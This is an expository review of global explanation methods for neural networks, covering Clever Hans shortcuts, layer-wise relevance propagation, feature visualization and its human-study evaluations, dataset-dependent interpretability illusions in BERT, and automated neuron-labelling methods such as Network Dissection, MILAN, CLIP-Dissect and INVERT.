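# Explaining Neural Networks Globally through Their Neurons and Prototypical Behaviours

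## What does it mean to explain a neural network globally?

A global explanation of a neural network describes what the trained model has learned, or how it behaves across many inputs, whereas a local explanation covers a single answer. Some global methods describe in words what the network's individual computing units respond to. Others summarise thousands of decisions with a few typical ones. People want such explanations because a good test score doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier (a Fisher vector model, an older technique than deep networks) that recognised horses largely by a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. On the test images, its average precision for horses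 was 80.45%, against 81.60% for a neural network that based its decision on the animal, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model reaches right answers through a feature that only happens to accompany them in the data. The name comes from a horse who seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount that he could not do sums but in about 90 percent of cases picked up the correct answer from the questioner's reaction. Their machine examples include a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and a network that told wolves from huskies mainly by snow. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidences, so a model that relies on them can score well and still fail to recognise a boat on a trailer.

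### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the layer below puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, neuron j computes

a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

where a_i is the output of neuron i in the layer below, w_ij is the weight on the connection from i to j, b_j is a constant and ρ is the nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result a_j is the neuron's activation for the given input. Training sets the weights. After that they stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. The bottom layer receives the pixels or words, and the top layer of a classifier puts out one score per class.

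Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position of the picture, which produces a grid of numbers rather than the single number in the definition above. Researchers call this grid a channel, and they commonly treat the whole channel as one neuron and take its maximum or average as the activation.

A neuron acquires its role through training rather than by design, so a researcher has to discover that role by observing the neuron or intervening on it. To observe it, the researcher runs a collection of inputs, called a probe dataset, through the model and records the neuron's activations. The inputs that activate the neuron most then serve as its description. *DORA* (2022) distinguishes between real examples picked from such a dataset and synthetic ones that an optimiser generates. To intervene, the researcher ablates the neuron, which means switching it off, typically by setting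 its activation to zero, and measures how the output changes.

What activates a neuron can differ from what the network uses it for. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to grass. A probe dataset full of meadows will show this response, but not whether the network uses grass to recognise horses, which depends on the weights leading onward from the neuron. If ablating the neuron leaves the horse score unchanged, the network may not use it for that class, or other neurons may carry the same information. A null result from ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a large effect. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are a further difficulty.

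### Local and global explanations

A local explanation of an image classifier's decision is usually a heatmap that colours each pixel by its relevance, a score for how much the pixel contributed to the output. A global explanation describes the model rather than its decision on a single input, for example by showing what its neurons represent or which features it uses to recognise a class.

Papers differ on what counts as a global explanation. *ProToMEx* (2026) includes any explanation of how a classifier behaves for an entire class, without reference to a specific instance. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call explanations of a class "semi-local" and reserve "global" for explanations of the whole model and its neurons. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, use a gradual scale with no hard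 border. From here on, "global" includes explanations of a class. This broader usage suits auditing better because a fault like the source tag affects one class and can leave the others unaffected.

The kind of explanation a person needs depends on their role. Samek and Müller give a medical example. A patient may be content to hear that their blood sugar is too high, and a doctor may want to know about an unusual relation between two blood values. A hospital or the US Food and Drug Administration would rather see the patterns the system has learned from many patients.

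A global explanation can be built from local ones. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) outlines a progression from explaining single instances to explaining groups of instances, then parts of the model, and finally the whole model. A linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, so one list of weights explains all its decisions. In a nonlinear model, the important features change from input to input, so simply averaging local explanations works poorly. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its ship heatmaps highlights the centre of the image, which doesn't reveal that the network uses the wheelhouse or the sails. A useful summary has to separate the model's decision strategies, the recurring ways in which it uses features to reach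 the same output.

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) argue that global explanations alone are insufficient for people affected by a deployed model's risky decision, because they care about that particular decision. They also consider local explanations alone insufficient, because someone has to read each one, which is laborious and introduces the reader's own bias. They propose comparing each new decision with the model's typical ones, so that a person only needs to look closely at the unusual cases.

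### Added after training or built in

Post-hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained, without altering it. Other networks have the explanation built into their structure, so the computation that produces an answer also supplies the reasons for it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such network, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new image with image parts it has stored for each class and combines the similarities into a classification.

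A post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the prediction, and Wan and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the model's true reasoning. Building the explanation into the network constrains what the network can compute and may reduce accuracy, though Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the ordinary counterpart. A built-in explanation is also not automatically global. The ProtoPNet studied in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) has 2,000 stored parts, and explaining each of them again for every test image gives no coherent account of the model. Auditors often have to use post-hoc methods because someone else has already trained the network with accuracy in mind.

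### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Several of the global methods rest on a local, post-hoc one, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. It starts from one output of the network, such as the score for "horse", and treats that score as a quantity of relevance to hand out. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

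R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i in the lower layer to neuron j, usually the activation a_i times the weight w_ij. The fraction is i's share of the total contribution to j. The outer sum adds up the relevance i receives from all the upper-layer neurons it feeds.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs. The first input made three quarters of the total contribution, so it gets a relevance of 6, and the second gets the remaining 2. If the first input also fed another neuron in the upper layer and inherits 1 from it, its total relevance is 7.

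The 6 and the 2 add up to the original 8, which illustrates the principle of conservation. The relevances in every layer, down to the pixels, sum to the output score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to electric current, which divides at the nodes of a circuit but keeps the same total. Conservation also makes it easy to total the relevance inside an object's outline and compare it with the total for the background.

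An older technique, sensitivity analysis, scores each pixel by how steeply the output changes when the pixel changes. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, this shows what would make the image more or less like a car, whereas decomposing the score shows what makes it a car.

For global explanation, it is useful to stop the backward pass at a middle layer, which gives a relevance for each neuron there for a single decision. A neuron's activation shows that it responded, while its relevance estimates how much that response contributed to the output. The grass neuron from before could have a high activation on every horse picture but a relevance near zero.

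But Bach and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful, and there are now several rules for distributing relevance. The rules give different results when some contributions are negative, meaning that an input lowered the neuron's activation. The table applies five of them, using the formulas that Lapuschkin and colleagues list, to a neuron with relevance 8 and contributions of 3 and −1.

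| Rule | Relevance of the input contributing 3 | Relevance of the input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 (positive contributions only) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| Flat rule (equal shares) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 9.6 | −3.2 | 6.4 |

The ε-rule reduces the very large relevance values that the basic rule produces when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the inputs get 240 and −232, which still add up to 8 but would dominate any heatmap. Adding a small constant ε to the denominator shrinks these values but loses some relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that LRP conserves relevance by construction, but *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists the ε-rule among the few rules that break the underlying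 condition, and the arithmetic in the last row confirms this.

The flat rule has a different weakness. It ignores contributions, so an input with a weight of zero receives as much relevance as its neighbours. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that under certain rules, an input the model never uses can still receive relevance. Practitioners therefore use different rules for different layers, and the same work reports that this produces maps more faithful to the model than any single rule does. High relevance still only suggests that a feature matters, and ablation is the way to check.

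LRP can also be applied to models other than neural networks. It has rules for Fisher vector models, and researchers found the source tag by using them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make LRP work on any architecture by applying it to the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch records to compute gradients.

### Three meanings of "prototype"

In one usage, a prototype is an artificial ideal input for a class. Montavon and colleagues find it by searching for the input x that maximises log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖². For an image, the search adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the class probability, while the penalty, whose strength is set by λ, keeps the pixel values small. With only this penalty, the results for image classes are mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour. The network responds strongly to them, but they often look like nothing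 in nature.

In ProtoPNet and similar models, prototypes are stored image parts, such as a patch showing a bird's head, and the network cannot compute its answer without them.

Dreyer and colleagues use "prototype" in another sense, to mean a representative decision. Their prototype is a typical case of the model reaching a given output, described by how much each neuron contributed, and it stands for one decision strategy. A network might typically recognise flamingos by feathers, red colour and water, and have a separate prototype for flamingos photographed from another distance. The prototype typifies how the model uses the image, so two photographs that look alike to a person can fall under different prototypes if the network relied on different things in them. From here on, "prototype" has this meaning unless marked otherwise.

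### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor wants to know which features the model uses, which of them it should not use, and on which inputs it will fail.

Which features a network uses is an empirical question. An auditor can find candidates from relevance scores and the inputs that activate neurons, then test them by ablating neurons or editing images.

No explanation method can determine whether a model should use a feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting horses with the tag was perfectly valid within the horse dataset. The rule is wrong only given what people want a horse detector for. Using water to recognise boats is harder to judge than using the tag, because boats do float, and a person trying to identify a distant shape would also count the sea as evidence. It becomes a fault if the model will have to recognise boats in dry dock, so the auditor needs to know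 where the model will be used.

To predict a model's failures, we need to know both the feature and where the model uses it. A model that relies on water to recognise boats should miss a boat on a trailer and may report boats on an empty lake, and an auditor can test it on such pictures. As Zhang and colleagues note, interpretability does not make a model more reliable, but it can make potential failures easier to detect. The predictions also depend on describing the feature accurately. If the neuron labelled "water" responds to any smooth blue area, the model may classify the lake correctly for the wrong reason and fail on a blue gymnasium floor that nobody thought to test.

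## How can one see what a neuron responds to?

A researcher can find out what a neuron responds to by looking for real inputs that activate it strongly or by computing an artificial one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly at edges in certain orientations. An artificial network is far easier to study this way, because software can record every neuron's activation on every image.

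### Activating examples

The simpler method selects the inputs in a probe dataset that activate the neuron most strongly. For image networks, people usually take the top nine images.

Photographs rarely show only one thing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. More pictures of birds on branches don't help, and the dataset may not contain a picture that would show which it is. The top nine pictures can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in CaffeNet, an image classifier, responded to both human and lion faces. If its top nine pictures were all of human faces, they would not show that it also responds to lion faces.

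### Feature visualization

Feature visualization applies to any neuron the kind of search that produced the artificial class prototypes of Montavon and colleagues. It starts from random noise. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the activation. It then moves all the pixels a little that way, a procedure known as gradient ascent. The goal is the image

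x* = arg max_x [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and R(x) is a regularisation term, a penalty for looking unnatural. One step of the search is

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t − ε₂ ∂R(x_t)/∂x_t

with ε₁ and ε₂ setting how far the image moves towards a higher activation and a lower penalty.

Without R, the search usually ends in noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern. This happens partly because the objective depends only on activation, and many arrangements of pixels activate a neuron strongly without resembling any photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) adds a cause inside the network, though it leaves the full explanation open. Some layers skip positions as they scan the image, or merge neighbouring values, and this puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient,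 which the search then adds to the picture.

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A noisy row of four pixels with the values 2, 9, 2, 9 has a penalty of 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, while a clean edge, 2, 2, 9, 9, has a penalty of 7. If the noisy row produced an activation of 20 and the edge an activation of 15, the search without R would choose the noise. With R, the noise scores 20 − 21 = −1 and the edge scores 15 − 7 = 8, so the search would choose the edge.

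Total variation still penalises the edge, though, so it also suppresses some detail that the neuron may respond to. Other regularisers have drawbacks too. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that keep activating the neuron after such changes. A stronger approach trains a second network, called a generator, to produce realistic pictures and searches only among the pictures it can produce. The results look most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which features come from the neuron and which from the generator.

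Synthetic images are useful because they can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. An image optimised for a feather neuron should contain feathers but doesn't need a sky. However, the search usually produces a single extreme image, and new starting points often lead to similar results. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images at once and favours differences between them. For one neuron, this produced several kinds of balls. For another, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the neuron is polysemantic. Favouring differences can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

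### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Synthetic images can look convincing without telling a person anything useful about the neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict what activates a neuron. The neurons were whole channels in Inception V1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one neuron and then had to decide which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references were photographs from the dataset in some trials and feature visualizations made by the method of *Feature Visualization* in others. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

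| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Synthetic images helped, since participants without any references performed close to chance. But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Experts did no better than lay people. It made little difference whether the researchers picked neurons with especially clear visualizations or drew them at random, so the choice of flattering examples in publications doesn't explain the method's reputation.

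One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images claim these show a neuron's preference more precisely. This is a good reply for an auditor whose model will process real photographs. But a participant who sees nine birds and then picks the test image with a bird is right whether the neuron responds to feathers or to beaks. High accuracy therefore shows that people can match images, though they may not have identified the feature.

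The experiment tested one network from around 2014, and there was reason to hope that larger ones would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more neurons, so it might not need to use each one for several features. Networks trained on more data also make more human-like decisions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

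People predicted neurons' responses no better in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine models, and the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every model where the two could be compared. Zimmermann and colleagues left vision transformers, a newer kind of network, out of this comparison because they found no method they trusted for making the synthetic images. Synthetic images were noticeably more useful for one model trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still helped far more.

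The study could have missed a small benefit, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of neurons to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. They also had no access to the largest vision model of the time, though they thought that including it was unlikely to change their conclusions.

The trials so far used two test photographs from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. A second result, which matters more to auditors, comes from repeating the test on two of the models with less extreme photographs. These started at the 99th percentile of activation, which is still a strong response, since only 10,000 images in a dataset of a million would activate the neuron more. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th percentile. The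 neurons that people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster of the strongest images that could have made the harder test unfair. A more natural reading of the results is that people who study the images that activate a neuron most strongly learn to recognise such images and little else about the neuron.

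### One neuron, several datasets

Even a description of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can depend on which dataset the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for such inputs in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and recorded the activations of the neurons in its final layer.

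The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. In a collection from the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, and a researcher with only this dataset would probably call 221 a song-title neuron. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

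To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random ones, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. However, a neuron's patterns differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random weighted combinations of neurons. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples therefore seems to be very weak evidence that the neuron detects that theme.

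Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content. If one sentence about song lyrics happens to lie far out in some direction, others will lie close by, and together they fill the top ten. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. In the Quora data, one convoluted question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. Such unusual sentences explain only part of the effect, which persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

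The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator. Some found a pattern in about half of the sets they saw, while one found more than one per set on average.

Some of BERT's neurons track the same thing across datasets. The researchers counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within any single dataset, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. That 1.9% is small but far above chance. An auditor needs more than one dataset to recognise these consistent meanings.

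The study covers one fairly old language model, mostly at its last layer, and the annotators judged only 25 sets from neurons. The size of the effect in image networks is an open question, but the same risk exists wherever a dataset covers only part of what a model may encounter.

Suppose an auditor has only the horse dataset with its source tags, and a neuron's top nine images all show meadows. This shows that meadows activate the neuron most strongly among these pictures, but not that it is a meadow neuron, since its top images in a dataset of street scenes might all be green buses. The narrower claim may be enough if the model will only see similar pictures, but it is of little use for predicting failures in new settings, which is usually the auditor's task. Splitting the dataset by photographer or location and comparing the top examples of each part would catch some errors, but not those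 caused by a coincidence that all the parts share. A simple precaution is to mix in random sets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and see how often people find a theme in those too.

### Does the network process synthetic images like photographs?

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a probe dataset in the same way, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give reasons in *Don't trust your eyes* to doubt that it is the remedy. They argue that if a synthetic cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on its way through the network as a photograph of a cat does.

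They tested this with the output neurons of Inception V1, because each corresponds to a known class. At every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a real cat as to those for a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

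Differences in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, would be acceptable, but the gap extends into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where it is a more serious problem. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, a claim somewhat stronger than the data support. Some of the gap may exist because photographs of cats also have sofas and lawns in common, which a good synthetic cat should leave out. The participants who reached 82% with synthetic images were also learning something true about how neurons respond to photographs. The test does show that a synthetic image can activate the right output by an unusual route, so its details may play no part when the network processes a photograph of a cat.

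Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a perfect feature visualization could guarantee. Suppose it gives us the images that produce a neuron's highest and lowest possible activations, along with those activations, say 10 and 0. If we then guess 5 for any other image, we will never be wrong by more than 5. They prove that for a neural network, no method of prediction based on this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron, there is another with the same two extreme images and activations that responds so differently to other images that the method fails on it. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether the activation will be closer to 10 or to 0. Such guarantees require strong extra knowledge, for example that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

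This describes the worst case, and the neurons of a trained network may be more predictable. But the same reasoning applies to real photographs. A neuron's nine top photographs also come from one end of its range, so they don't show how it responds in the middle. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues measured just below the top.

A model's owner can manipulate feature visualizations, and activating examples too, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on either alone.

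### Looking beyond the top nine

The easiest improvement is to look at more images. In the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues, people who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs did far better than those who saw only one strongly activating photograph. Weakly activating photographs can rule out guesses. If a neuron responds to a bird on a branch but barely responds to a bare branch, the branch alone doesn't explain the response. The same increase in the number of images helped less with synthetic images.

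Adding more of the images that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't show what activates it moderately, so it makes sense to sample from the whole range. A dataset allows this, while optimisation normally produces only inputs with extreme activations. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, shows a neuron that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges of its activation. Moderate activations also matter because the highest ones may account for only a small share of the neuron's effect on the output. An auditor interested mainly in that effect can rank inputs by the neuron's relevance instead of its activation.

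If the images have labels, software can use the neuron's full range of activations without anyone looking at the images. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, score a proposed concept by how often an image that shows it activates the neuron more than an image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every image with the concept activates the neuron more than every image without it. The concept "water" would score poorly for a neuron that responds to water only in its top nine images.

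None of this helps with inputs that the dataset lacks, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. A second dataset is most informative if it differs from the first in the way the model's future inputs might. For a boat classifier, the second dataset could include pictures from boatyards.

Synthetic images can still suggest what a neuron might respond to, but Geirhos and colleagues advise using them to explore rather than confirm, and always together with examples from a dataset. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron for which this worked. The first synthetic image showed eyes and curved edges, like the top of a dog's head. A more varied set included some images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. The activating examples from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon whose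 colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

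## How are neurons in image models labelled in words?

A labelling method gives each neuron a word, a formula or a sentence describing what activates it. With only example images that activate a neuron, a person has to work out the label, which takes too long when one layer can have 2,048 neurons. Labels also let an auditor search a whole network for neurons that respond to "watermark" or "snow". The methods differ mainly in where the words come from and in how much of a neuron's activity they have to fit.

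### Matching neurons with hand-drawn masks

The first automated method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), treats each neuron as if its task were to outline one concept in a picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept.

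Network Dissection runs every Broden image through the network. A channel produces a coarse grid of activations, so the software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. It then keeps only the positions where the activation is among the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole dataset. These positions form a mask M, and the software compares it with the mask L of each concept:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

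Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, water covers 300, and 100 pixels are in both masks. The union has 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The neuron takes the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

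IoU scores are low partly because the neuron's mask is so small, which makes that cutoff stricter than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the neuron's mask covers 0.5%, the score is only 0.1 even when the whole mask lies on the concept.

Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether a label described most of 15 highlighted image patches. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and people had already interpreted them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the Broden dataset has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to.

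Bau and colleagues also found that AlexNet's neurons matched nameable concepts far better than random combinations of neurons did. When they mixed the 256 last-layer channels by a random rotation, which preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, random combinations had seemed to have themes about as often as single neurons did.

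Network Dissection can only label neurons with concepts in the Broden dataset, and adding a concept means drawing new masks for it. A neuron may therefore get the closest available word instead of an accurate one. For example, a person described one AlexNet neuron as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

### Combining concepts

Network Dissection gives a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars at most one of these labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU but joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, suppose 150 of the 300 water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on only 10 of those. The formula "water AND NOT blue" then covers 150 pixels, and the neuron is active on 90 of them. Its IoU is 90/260, or about 0.35, which is higher than the 0.25 for "water".

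There are too many formulas to try them all, so the software uses beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations. Beam search may miss the best formula, and the paper proposes a method that finds it.

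Mu and Andreas applied their method to a network that classifies scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing longer formulas should not lower the average, since the search can keep a short one. Individual examples are therefore more informative than the average. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that neuron includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

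A person still has to judge whether the concepts in a formula are related. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 31% to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. But a formula that seems to join unrelated concepts may instead approximate a single concept that Broden has no label for. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that responds to vertical rails.

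A neuron with a clear label is also not necessarily doing something sensible. The scene classifier was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained neurons. But a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs, because the neurons that were easiest to explain had learned crude shortcuts, such as reacting to the word "sleeping".

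The original method needs pixel masks drawn by people. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark of labelling methods, notes that it also works mainly for convolutional neurons. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to draw the masks instead, so users can add concepts freely.

### Captions in free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, which describes neurons in phrases. For example, "patches of grass near animals" describes one neuron in a scene classifier, and even a long formula cannot express that description. They showed people the 15 images that most activated each neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven models, and the researchers trained a captioning model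 on these descriptions.

For a new neuron, MILAN generates candidate captions and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would write caption d for the neuron's images E, and p(d) is the probability of that caption for any neuron at all. The second term, with λ = 0.2, penalises captions that would suit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 both for these images and in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 for these images and 0.001 in general. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.84 and −1.14, so the more specific caption wins.

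MILAN's captions agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did on networks that the captioning model had not seen. This comparison is biased towards MILAN, which was trained to imitate such descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues call it a sanity check, not direct evidence that the method is useful or reliable. In one application, they used the captions to find neurons that responded to text in a classifier whose training images contained misleading text. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust.

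MILAN needs no masks for the new network, but it depends on its collection of human descriptions and can fail on unfamiliar things. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Sometimes it produces only a vague phrase such as "similar color patterns".

### An image-text model in place of human labels

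*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons using CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text that can score how well any phrase matches any picture. The method requires no human labels for the images or neurons. The user supplies a set of images and a list of words. CLIP scores every word on every image, and the network being studied provides the neuron's activation on the same images. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations across the images.

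Cosine similarity measures this match poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng focus on images that strongly activate the neuron and use a softened version of MILAN's formula. The images don't need labels, and the default list is the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, took four minutes. SemanticLens, a later auditing tool, also uses an image-text model to make neurons searchable.

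Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels using output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. With the same list of Broden concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the output neurons tested in a scene classifier, and Network Dissection for 44%. Output neurons are easier to label than neurons inside the network because training forces each one to respond to one named class. People judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons to be a good match 65.5% of the time.

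CLIP-Dissect is still limited to its list of words and normally returns only one entry from it. It cannot label what CLIP fails to recognise, and it sometimes gives a concept that is too high-level for the neuron. Bykov and colleagues object more generally that the labels come from a second model that is itself unexplained, which is also true of MILAN.

### Ranking concepts with a significance test

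INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, needs only images labelled with the concepts they show, so it avoids both the second model and the masks. Every image that shows the concept is paired with every image that doesn't, and the score, described earlier, is the fraction of pairs in which the image with the concept produces the higher activation. If two images with the concept produce activations of 8 and 3, and three without it produce 5, 2 and 1, there are six pairs. The 8 is higher than all three activations without the concept and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. INVERT also combines concepts into formulas, and does so faster than Mu and Andreas's method because it compares labels rather than masks.

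This score is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so it comes with a significance test. For one neuron, a deliberately poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own explanations all had p-values below 0.005. An IoU of 0.05 doesn't show whether chance could have produced it. However, INVERT picks the best of many concepts, which will often look significant by luck. A careful auditor would correct for the number of concepts tried or repeat the test on new images.

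INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three image classifiers, while Network Dissection did so for about 19%. Part of this gap may come from the object masks that Network Dissection needs, which Bykov and colleagues had to make from rectangular boxes around the objects. The two methods scored almost the same on two networks that outline objects.

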